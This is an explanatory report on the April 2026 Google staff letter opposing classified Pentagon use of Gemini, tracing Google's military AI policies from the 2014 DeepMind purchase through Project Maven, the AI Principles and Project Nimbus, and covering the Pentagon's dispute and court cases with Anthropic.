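# The April 2026 Google staff letter against classified Pentagon AI work

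## What the staff asked Google to refuse

On 27 April 2026 more than 600 Google employees wrote to the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him not to let the US military use Google's artificial intelligence (AI) for classified work. The signatories worked at Google DeepMind, Google Cloud and other divisions, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google was then negotiating with the Pentagon over the classified use of Gemini, its flagship AI model. Google signed the deal the same day, at 4 p.m. according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

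The staff asked Pichai to "refuse to make our AI systems available for classified workloads", as quoted in CBS News' *Hundreds of Google workers urge CEO to refuse classified AI work*. This request did not extend to Google's unclassified work for the Pentagon, which was already well under way. In 2025 the Pentagon had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with several AI companies, including Google, according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). In December of that year Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its own workforce. Google Cloud (2025) put that workforce at 3 million civilian and military personnel and suggested they could use Gemini for tasks such as summarising policy handbooks, drawing up compliance checklists, pulling key terms out of contract documents and writing risk assessments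 for operational planning.

By early May 2026, the War Department counted more than 1.3 million people who had used GenAI.mil, including those who used tools other than Gemini. Google had also begun to supply agents, programs that carry out a task for a user with little supervision. In March, seven weeks before the letter, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) that the agents would start on unclassified networks, where most of the users were, and move to classified ones later.

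The April deal extended an existing relationship. Google told Bloomberg that it had amended its contract with the Pentagon, and eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026) says this was the $200 million contract. According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, a company spokesperson said the earlier agreement dated from November. If Pichai had done exactly what the staff asked, Gemini would have stayed on GenAI.mil.

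### The people and organisations

Pichai heads both Google and its parent company, Alphabet. The signatories included employees of Google DeepMind, the research laboratory that builds Gemini, and Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and sells AI services to other organisations. DeepMind was an independent company until Google bought it in 2014. Google Public Sector handles Google Cloud's business with government.

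Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, was its chief executive when Google signed the Pentagon deal. He had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Jeff Dean, one of Google's first 30 employees, was its chief scientist and co-led the Gemini effort. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Alex Turner recalls that both men had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner was a research scientist at DeepMind who campaigned inside the company against the deal.

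Hassabis and Dean have both left the posts they held in April. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over its daily operations. Dean left Google after 27 years to co-found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate scientific and engineering research, with Alphabet as a founding investor. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, discussed these changes alongside delayed models and a series of senior departures, and did not connect them with the Pentagon contract.

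Michael was the government official who spoke most often about AI suppliers, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had made the rapid adoption of commercial AI a priority. Google was one of several suppliers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Elon Musk's xAI already had classified agreements. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon named eight companies whose AI it would put on classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no start date or prices. Anthropic was not on the list, although its model, Claude, was already running on classified networks. The company had fallen out with the Pentagon over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

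### What Gemini could do for a military

Gemini is a general-purpose model that can translate a letter, describe a photograph, summarise a long report or write a computer program. Its value to a military depends largely on the data and other software that users connect to it. When Google confirmed the April agreement, its spokesperson listed logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation, fleet maintenance and the defence of critical infrastructure as areas of its government work, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Reuters noted that classified networks also carry mission planning and weapons targeting. The Pentagon describes the classified agreements in very general terms, saying it expects the models to help its staff combine data, understand a situation and make decisions.

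AI mostly reaches military headquarters through software called decision-support systems. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes these systems in general and is not an account of Gemini. The software takes in many kinds of information, organises it into a shared store of knowledge, and produces reports or suggestions for each user. It then automates some of the steps that follow a decision, such as formatting and sending orders.

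The first of these jobs is mostly sorting. A headquarters receives far more sensor readings, satellite images, intelligence reports, weather data, messages from its own units and social media posts than its staff can read. AI can link items that concern the same place or unit and flag unusual behaviour by an adversary. US forces were already using chatbot-style tools for intelligence analysis during deployments by the spring of 2025, according to CSET's *Phase two of military AI has arrived* (2025).

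Planning draws on the same store of information. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a system that could show a planner which artillery units are likely to run short of ammunition and suggest ways to resupply them. They also think AI could considerably shorten the planning of air sorties, which now needs 72 hours of lead time to coordinate aircraft and crews. Both are proposals for systems that do not yet exist.

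Targeting is the oldest of these uses. A decision-support system can list and rank likely threats for an officer who directs artillery and missile fire, and suggest which unit is best placed to attack each one. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used one such system, Maven Smart System, to do targeting work with 20 people that had taken about 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. The military has also used a language model, Claude, to sort through data and identify potential targets, according to The Washington Post's *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*. US commanders say that a person decides whether to fire after the software makes its suggestions.

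Models such as Gemini also write code, which has mundane military uses. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that much of the data planners need sits in slides and home-made spreadsheets belonging to individual units. A model can quickly write small programs that read these files and put their contents into a common format, but it cannot make units hand them over, which the pair regard as the harder problem.

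None of this requires Gemini to run inside a weapon. A Google researcher who asked for anonymity told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that large language models are at present too slow and too large to build into something like a drone. A model of Gemini's size runs on banks of specialised chips in a data centre, with a large power supply and cooling system, while a small drone has to carry its own computer and battery. The model also produces its answer piece by piece, which can take seconds, and a drone in flight needs steering corrections many times a second. A drone could send data to a distant data centre by radio, but that adds delay, and an enemy can jam the link. Smaller programs that do one thing, such as recognising a vehicle in a video image, can fit on board. A large model running on a server can still help to choose what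 a drone attacks.

### The terms of the dispute

A classified workload is any use of a computer system or AI model on information or operations that the government keeps secret, such as asking Gemini to summarise secret reports on a foreign missile base. The US government has three main levels of classification, which the German broadcaster DW lists as confidential, secret and top secret. The Pentagon also grades its computing environments by "Impact Level". Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified information, and the War Department (2025) certified the tools on GenAI.mil at that level. Level 6 handles secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense. The eight companies' agreements cover Levels 6 and 7.

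Much classified work takes place on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the public internet or to the supplier's systems. If Gemini ran on such a network, Google's engineers would not see what officers asked it or how it answered.

An application programming interface (API) is the agreed format in which one program sends requests to another. API access means using a model through such requests, without holding or retraining the model. A Pentagon planning tool, for example, might send Gemini a batch of supply reports through an API and receive a list of shortages in return. Google described what it was giving the Pentagon in April as API access. A supplier can also provide API access on an air-gapped network by installing its model on machines inside the network, where other programs can send it requests.

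Safety settings and filters are adjustable controls that make a model refuse or block certain requests. A filter might stop an ordinary customer from getting detailed advice about explosives, and the supplier might relax it for a bomb-disposal unit. The model also learns to refuse some requests during training, so it may still refuse after a filter is relaxed.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. One example is a munition that circles over an area, detects a radar station and dives on it without anyone approving that particular attack. The definition excludes a drone that flies itself to a set point and waits for an operator's order to fire, as well as software that recommends a target to an officer who then decides. The Pentagon's policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, uses a very similar definition. That wording may change,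 because President Donald Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year.

Domestic mass surveillance is the collection or analysis of data on large numbers of people inside the United States without individual suspicion. An agency would be doing this if it bought the location records of millions of American phones and used a model to work out where each owner lives, works and worships. AI matters here because it can combine scattered data into detailed pictures of many people's lives at once. The term doesn't cover a wiretap on a single suspect under a court order, or surveillance of people abroad on any scale.

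"Any lawful use" is contract language that lets the government use a model for anything the law allows. Under such a clause, the Pentagon could switch a model from translating documents to helping select targets without the supplier's permission, as long as the new use was legal. Officials say the phrase gives them flexibility while keeping them within US law and military procedures, according to The Washington Post. Reuters reported that Google's version reads "any lawful government purpose".

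## 2014 to 2025: Google's promises on military AI and how they changed

### The condition on DeepMind's sale

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. According to TIME, Google promised DeepMind's leaders as part of the sale that their AI would never be used for military or surveillance purposes. Neither company has published the agreement, and outsiders know about it only from a few later statements.

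Hassabis spoke publicly about ruling out military work in November 2015, at a lecture in the British Museum, after an audience member said he had "taken the Yankee dollar". *Will smart machines out-create us?* (Bell, 2015) records his answer that DeepMind had joined Google partly because senior people at Google liked its idea of an ethics committee, and that "we had already ruled out obvious things such as military or intelligence applications". This is good evidence that DeepMind had excluded military work by about the time of the sale. Hassabis did not say whether Google had agreed to the exclusion in writing.

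An anonymous source familiar with the sale told Hodson, for *DeepMind and Google*, an article in the Economist's magazine 1843, that the two companies had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. It dealt with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could match people at every kind of intellectual task. If DeepMind ever built one, an Ethics Board would control the core technology, and Google could not take it over alone. Another source told Hodson that all three of DeepMind's founders sat on the board. Nobody outside the companies has shown whether the agreement also banned military use.

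The best evidence for a contractual ban is an April 2025 interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025). The journalist said Hassabis had signed a contract under which Google would not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and asked whether he had compromised. Hassabis said he did not think so and explained why Google had changed its policy. He did not dispute that the contract had existed, so it probably did. But without the text, outsiders cannot tell how long the ban was meant to last, whether it covered Google's customers as well as Google, or how it ended.

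The Ethics Board met only once, TIME reported, and Google soon replaced it with a company-wide policy, the AI Principles. In 2021 DeepMind's leaders tried and failed to win more autonomy. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other AI research team, Google Brain, and DeepMind's technology became part of what Google Cloud sold to governments and armed forces.

### Project Maven and the protest of 2018

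Google's first public dispute over military AI concerned Project Maven. The Pentagon set up the project in 2017 to have software review some of the video from American drones, which were recording far more than analysts could watch. Google joined as a subcontractor that year, under a contract that Bloomberg's *Google Won't Renew Pentagon AI Drone Deal After Staff Backlash* (2018) dates to September.

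Google's staff later described the software as a customised "AI surveillance engine", in a letter reprinted by IT-Online (2018). It worked on wide-area motion imagery, in which an airborne camera continuously films a large stretch of ground. The software detected vehicles and other objects in the film, tracked their movements and passed the results to the Pentagon. Such programs are trained on many images in which people have marked the objects. The program then marks the objects it recognises in each new frame, and can follow a lorry along a road by matching the marks from one frame to the next. An analyst can then go straight to the flagged passages instead of watching hours of film.

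Google told the technology website Gizmodo in March 2018 that the software was for "non-offensive uses only", according to Global News. Many employees disagreed, because a drone crew needs to track a vehicle in order to attack it. A New York Times article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'* reported that the software could improve the targeting of drone strikes.

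Most of the staff knew nothing of Maven until early 2018, when an employee wrote about it without permission on Google's internal social network. *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019) describes what followed, based on interviews with 32 current and former employees. Several senior engineers had already taken their concerns to management. Executives told worried employees that Maven was defensive, and held three meetings on the ethics of AI. At a weekly company-wide meeting in March, a woman who had left the Department of Defense to avoid working on military technology asked how she could tell management that this was not acceptable. Co-founder Sergey Brin replied that being able to ask the question there was itself a powerful voice. Employees organising against Maven made sure that someone asked about it at the meeting every week. They also kept count of resignations, handed out stickers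 and mocked the project on an internal meme site.

Google staff had meanwhile written to Pichai, and in April 2018 their letter reached the New York Times. It opened, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." The staff argued that the contract put Google's reputation at risk and betrayed its users' trust. South Asia Citizens Wire's *We believe that Google should not be in the business of war* (2018) reproduces the letter, in which they called it unacceptable to help the US government with military surveillance "and potentially lethal outcomes". Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, had told employees that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signatories answered that the military could easily use it to help with those tasks once Google had delivered it.

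The Google employees who signed the 2018 letter against Project Maven demanded that the company cancel the project at once, and that it publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". The signatories of the April 2026 letter asked for less in one respect, since they objected only to classified work.

The number of signatures grew over the spring. Asaro, a philosopher of technology who supported the protest, put it at more than 3,100 at the time of the first resignations, and Digital Trends put it above 4,000 in early June. Kowitt's final figure is nearly 5,000. Asaro also cited a Gizmodo report that more than a dozen people resigned over Maven. One employee who left was Laura Nolan, an engineer in Ireland (not the Fortune journalist of the same surname), whose work would have enabled later stages of the project. She told Kowitt that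 Google had presented itself as a happy company that organised information while "building several steps toward killer drones flying around".

On 1 June 2018, Greene told Google Cloud's staff at their weekly meeting that the company would not seek another Maven contract. She said the backlash had been terrible for the company, and that Google had taken on the project when it was pursuing military work more aggressively. Three people described her remarks to Gizmodo, as quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018).

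The staff had asked Google to cancel the project immediately, but it let the existing contract run out. Bloomberg gave March 2019 as the end date, while the Associated Press' *Reports* (2018) described an 18-month deal that ran to the end of 2019. An 18-month deal starting in September 2017 would have ended in March 2019, so Bloomberg's date is probably right.

Most of the activists considered the outcome a victory. At a conference later that year, Pichai played down their role, saying "We don't run the company by referendum" and that he had listened to the people who actually built AI. Other contractors, notably the data-analysis company Palantir, took over Google's work on Maven, which grew into the Maven Smart System that US forces now use for targeting.

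### The AI Principles of June 2018

Pichai published Google's AI Principles on 7 June 2018, six days after Greene's announcement. They began with seven objectives, among them that AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias and remain accountable to people. Google called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". A list followed under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue", with four entries:

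- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm, although Google would go ahead in spite of a material risk if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed it;
- weapons, and anything else "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people";
- surveillance tools that break "internationally accepted norms";
- technologies with a purpose contrary to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

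This was narrower than the policy the staff had demanded. A ban on "warfare technology" would have covered almost anything built for fighting a war, including software that plans supply convoys. Google's ban on weapons depended on a technology's principal purpose or implementation. It clearly covered missile guidance systems. Software that labels vehicles in drone footage was a harder case, since Google could argue that its main purpose was to help people interpret images, even if an officer later used the result to choose a target. The entry on surveillance might have covered such software, but Google did not define the norms it had in mind, and it kept the power to interpret its own rules.

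Google also said it would keep working with the armed forces in areas including cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and would look for more ways to help. When judging harmful uses, it said it would consider whether it was supplying a general-purpose tool or building something specially for a customer. This distinction became more important with Gemini, which customers can use for military work without asking Google to build anything new.

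### The pledge on lethal autonomous weapons

Several leading figures at Google made a stricter promise that summer by signing the *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, had written it for companies and individuals. Signatories agreed that "the decision to take a human life should never be delegated to a machine" and promised to "neither participate in nor support" work on lethal autonomous weapons at any stage, from development to sale and use.

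The institute announced the pledge on 18 July 2018 at an AI conference in Stockholm. Conn's *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018) reports that more than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed by then. Google DeepMind signed as an organisation. Its three co-founders, Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, signed as individuals, according to DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018). The World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots* (2018) lists Jeff Dean, then a head of AI research at Google, among the individual signatories.

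The signatories objected on moral grounds to letting a machine make a decision to kill for which other people, or no one, would be to blame. They also argued that such weapons would make killing less risky and harder to trace, and that one group acting alone could start an arms race that no international body could control. They called on governments to pass laws against the weapons and said they would hold themselves to the pledge until such laws existed.

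Conn used the usual definition of an autonomous weapon but limited it to systems that kill people, which excluded those that only defend against other weapons. Maven would have been compatible with most of the pledge, because its software passed information to people. The word "support" is harder to interpret. A researcher who trains a general-purpose model does not build a weapon, but has arguably supported one if the model's owner sells it to an army that uses it in a weapon.

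The pledge also had no means of enforcement beyond the signatories' reputations. DeepMind had signed as a laboratory, and the individuals had signed for themselves. None of them had committed Google Cloud, the division that dealt with the Pentagon.

### Out of JEDI and back into defence work

The AI Principles soon came up over a much larger contract, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI). The Pentagon planned to move much of its computing to a single commercial cloud supplier, for up to $10 billion over ten years. Google considered bidding but withdrew in October 2018, days before the deadline.

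Google said it withdrew from bidding for the Pentagon's $10 billion JEDI contract because it could not be sure the work would be consistent with its AI Principles, and because it lacked government security certifications that parts of the contract required. It added that it would have bid for portions of the work if the Pentagon had divided the contract among several suppliers. Because Google lacked the certifications, its withdrawal is weaker evidence of principle than the contract's value suggests. Google would have struggled to win against Amazon and Microsoft, which were further ahead in government computing. The Pentagon chose Microsoft, Amazon challenged the award in court, and the Pentagon cancelled JEDI in July 2021.

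Its replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), allowed several suppliers, which removed Google's objection to a single one. Thomas Kurian, who had succeeded Greene as head of Google Cloud, told staff in November 2021 that Google would bid if the Pentagon invited it. He acknowledged that some employees would disagree, and said that Google Cloud should serve the government where it was able to and the work met the AI Principles. In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded places on the contract to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The four could compete until 2028 for orders worth up to $9 billion in total, with no company guaranteed a particular share.

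JWCC covered computing at every level of classification, from public information to top secret. Google was willing to rent computers for secret military work more than three years before it supplied Gemini for the same purpose. It also began seeking the certifications it had lacked in 2018. In June 2022 it created Google Public Sector, and by 2024 it had approval to run an air-gapped version of its cloud for secret and top secret work. These steps drew far less protest than Maven had. Maven's purpose was plain, whereas a cloud contract does not specify in advance what the customer will do with the computers.

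### Project Nimbus and the firings of 2024

The next large protest was over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract signed in 2021 under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government. Some employees objected from the start, and the war in Gaza that began in October 2023 made their campaign more urgent. According to TIME's *Google Workers Revolt Over $1.2 Billion Contract With Israel*, about 40 Google employees were closely involved in organising the protest group No Tech for Apartheid in the spring of 2024, and its members said hundreds more sympathised.

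In March 2024 Google engineer Eddie Hatfield interrupted a speech in New York by Barak Regev, the head of Google's business in Israel. Regev said that one privilege of working at a company that represented democratic values was "giving space for different opinions". Google fired Hatfield three days later.

On 16 April employees held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, where they occupied Kurian's office. Police arrested nine of them. Google fired 28 people the next day and about 20 more over the following week, for a total of roughly 50 by the organisers' count. Google said the protesters had disrupted other people's work. The organisers replied that it had also fired people who had only stood nearby. Pichai wrote to all staff that Google was a business and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". In 2018 employees had put Maven on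 the agenda of the company-wide meeting week after week, and management had responded with meetings on ethics.

Google defended Nimbus by describing it as work for Israeli government ministries on its ordinary commercial cloud, under its standard terms of service. It said the contract was not "directed at highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services". In April 2024, TIME revealed that Google had a direct contract to supply cloud and AI services to Israel's defence ministry. Both statements can be true, since a defence ministry also runs payrolls and hospitals, but outsiders could not check how the ministry used the services.

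Google's acceptable use policy prohibited customers from using its products for violence that could cause death or serious injury. But Google workers told TIME that, for privacy reasons, the company saw little of how government customers used its systems, and that it might find it difficult or even impossible to tell whether a government was breaking that rule.

### The DeepMind letter of 2024

The revelations about Nimbus also troubled people at DeepMind, who were less used to having military customers. Nearly 200 of them, about 5% of the laboratory's staff, signed a letter dated 16 May 2024. They wrote that any involvement with armed forces or weapons manufacturers weakened DeepMind's standing as a leader in ethical AI and went against the AI Principles. They named no army and said the letter was "not about the geopolitics of any particular conflict", although it linked to reports on Nimbus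 and on the Israeli military's use of AI for surveillance and choosing targets in Gaza.

The signatories asked DeepMind's leaders to investigate whether armed forces and weapons manufacturers were using Google Cloud, cut off military users' access to DeepMind's technology, and set up a body to prevent such access in future. These demands went further than the AI Principles. As TIME pointed out, the Principles had never ruled out selling AI to military customers, and they let Google accept some risk of harm where it judged the benefits substantially greater. The signatories were in effect asking for a return to the condition DeepMind's founders had obtained in 2014.

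Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, answered the signatories at a staff meeting in June. According to notes of the meeting seen by TIME, she said that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weaponry or mass surveillance, and that Google Cloud's customers were legally bound by its terms. Her assurance covered DeepMind's own work but left customers' conduct to Google Cloud's contracts, which were what the signatories had complained about. By August Google had met none of the demands, four people with knowledge of the matter told TIME. A DeepMind employee had told the magazine in April that the laboratory no longer really controlled decisions about defence contracts.

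### The new AI Principles of February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the AI Principles with a new version that no longer listed applications the company would not pursue. Bloomberg compared the page with earlier screenshots and reported the deletion the same day in *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (Bloomberg Law, 2025). The table compares the 2018 text with the current version, Google's *Our AI Principles*.

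| Subject | June 2018 | Since February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Seven objectives and a list of four kinds of application Google would not pursue | Three principles: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, collaborative progress |
| Weapons | No weapons or other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people | No mention |
| Surveillance | No technologies for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | No mention |
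| International law and human rights | No technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles | Oversight, due diligence and feedback "to align with" widely accepted principles |
| Benefits and risks | Where there is a material risk of harm, go ahead only if the benefits substantially outweigh it | Develop and deploy AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks |
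| Human control | "Appropriate human direction and control" | "Appropriate human oversight" |
| Military work | Continues in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue | No mention |

Both versions of the principles call for weighing benefits against risks, which is why Hassabis could later say that nothing had changed in them. The 2018 version, however, also listed things that Google would not do. If an allied government had asked Google to design software that steers a munition to its target, Google would have had to refuse, however good the government's reasons. Under the new version, it may accept if it concludes that the military benefit is large enough. The commitment on human rights also became looser. Google had promised not to build technology whose purpose broke widely accepted principles, and it now promises procedures meant to keep its work in line with them.

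Google gave its reasons in a blog post, *Responsible AI*, by Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president. They wrote that since 2018 AI had grown from a niche research subject into a general-purpose technology used by billions of people. By the time of the post, governments and international bodies, including the G7 group of large economies, had published their own frameworks for developing it safely. Hassabis and Manyika also pointed to a worldwide competition for leadership in AI "within an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape". They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that protects people, promotes growth and "supports national security".

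The post did not mention the weapons and surveillance promises or explain why Google had dropped them. Fortune (2025) reported that when the news agency AFP asked about the deletion, a Google spokesperson referred it to the same post. AFP noted that the change came weeks after Pichai had attended President Trump's inauguration. The timing does not show that one led to the other, and Google had begun returning to defence contracts years earlier, under President Biden.

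Google's stated reasons explain some parts of the change better than others. The spread of AI is a good reason to revise rules written when AI was a research subject, and competition between states is a reason to help a democratic government defend itself. Neither required Google to drop every exclusion. It could, for instance, have kept a ban on autonomous weapons and still supplied AI to intelligence analysts.

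Hassabis explained part of the reasoning in his April interview with Perrigo. He said that the world had become much more dangerous and that nobody could assume democratic values would prevail. Powerful models were also freely available for anyone to download and use as they liked, so Google's refusal to supply a general-purpose model would deny an army little. He wanted Google's specialised work for governments to focus on defence against cyberattacks and biological threats, where he thought the company had a moral duty to help.

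Some limits outside the Principles remained. Google's terms of use still prohibited illegal uses of its services, and Hassabis and Manyika wrote that the company would continue to consider whether a project needed special development or only widely available technology. The 2018 weapons pledge was also unaffected, because DeepMind and the individual signatories had made it separately from Google's own rules.

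### The unclassified Pentagon contracts of 2025

Five months after the rewrite, in July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced the agreement with Google worth up to $200 million, though the Pentagon was not obliged to spend that much. Anthropic and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling that day, and OpenAI had received one in June. The office wanted the companies' help building AI agents for a range of military tasks, and said the technology would be used in intelligence, administration and what it called the "warfighting domain".

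When the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025, Hegseth announced the platform himself, and Google, which had played down its work on Maven, publicised Gemini's part in it. The office tasks that Google gave as examples would also have been acceptable under its 2018 Principles. Google said it would not use the Pentagon's data to train its public models. GenAI.mil was open only to unclassified work, so what Google would allow on classified networks was still unsettled at the end of the year.

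## January to April 2026: the Pentagon's new terms and the first protests inside Google

### The memo of 9 January

In a six-page memo to senior officials on 9 January 2026, Hegseth set out what the Pentagon wanted from its suppliers. The Department of War (2026) issued the memo as *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. Hegseth told the officials to build an "AI-first" force and to treat military AI as a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how reliably a model does what people intend.

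The instruction that mattered most to AI companies came near the end. It gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the Pentagon bought AI services. Hegseth also wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A usage policy lists what a supplier's customers may not do with its product. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) interprets this wording as covering technical controls as well as contract terms. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, concludes that the Pentagon would not want to rely on a model that refused a lawful military request because of its maker's safety policy.

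Other parts of the memo were directly relevant to Google. Hegseth wanted GenAI.mil, where Gemini was the first model, to serve the Pentagon's whole workforce "at all classification levels". He wanted the military to have new models within 30 days of their public release. One of his seven priority projects was to develop AI agents for managing battles, from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps between finding a target and attacking it. He also set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that could waive any requirement not set by statute. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on the memo, criticises this arrangement for letting officials negotiate away oversight such as testing and evaluation.

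### The ultimatum to Anthropic

Anthropic had already faced the same demand. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. When the company discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil in autumn 2025, the Pentagon told it to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these facts as undisputed.

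Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the two refusals in emails to Michael. Anthropic did not think Claude could conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, it argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user had intended. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing either limit, so the two sides were arguing over what the Pentagon would promise.

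Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and its partners, or Hegseth might take Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because Hegseth would be calling Anthropic a danger to national security while also treating it as essential.

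Amodei answered on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply chain risk label and barred defence contractors from any business with the company, including non-military business. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices at most 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

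OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the label. It accepted "any lawful use" and said that its terms still protected against the two uses Anthropic had refused. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later admitted that the deal was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Google was negotiating over the same kind of work, and the week had shown the possible consequences of refusing and how quickly a competitor would step in. Google also had a financial stake in Anthropic, and by late April it was investing up to $40 billion in the company, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*.

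### The court cases

Anthropic had to sue in two places because the Pentagon had applied the label under two laws. In California it challenged Trump's order and the label applied under a military procurement statute. In Washington it challenged the label applied under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which sends such cases directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court there.

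On 26 March Judge Rita Lin of the California court blocked the measures while the case continued, calling them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", meaning punishment for Anthropic's speech, as reported in Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al* (2026). The government appealed. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the version of the label it was reviewing, although the judges thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm in the meantime, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). That version was therefore still in force when Google signed its classified deal later that month, while the version before the California court remained blocked.

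Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August, and Anthropic won on nearly every claim. She found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, which officials had written after two of the three actions it was meant to support. They had since backed away from its main argument, that Anthropic kept secret access to Claude after installing it on government systems. The Pentagon had also kept negotiating with Anthropic after applying the label, and had told the company "we are very close here". Lin thought these negotiations were inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

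The judge did not question the Pentagon's freedom to choose its suppliers. A company in Google's position could infer from her ruling that the government may not punish a supplier for criticising its policies, but the ruling did not give such a company the right to sell AI to the Pentagon on its own terms.

Despite her decision, Michael posted in early September that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other label by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that leaving Claude in its systems was a risk of the kind the 2018 Act covers. According to Krumins (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority reasoned that weighing the risks of new technology was part of Hegseth's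 job and that he had stayed within his powers.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree to rehear the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. At the start of December 2026, Anthropic had won in California but lost in Washington, and the Washington label was still in force.

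### Google leaves a drone-swarm contest

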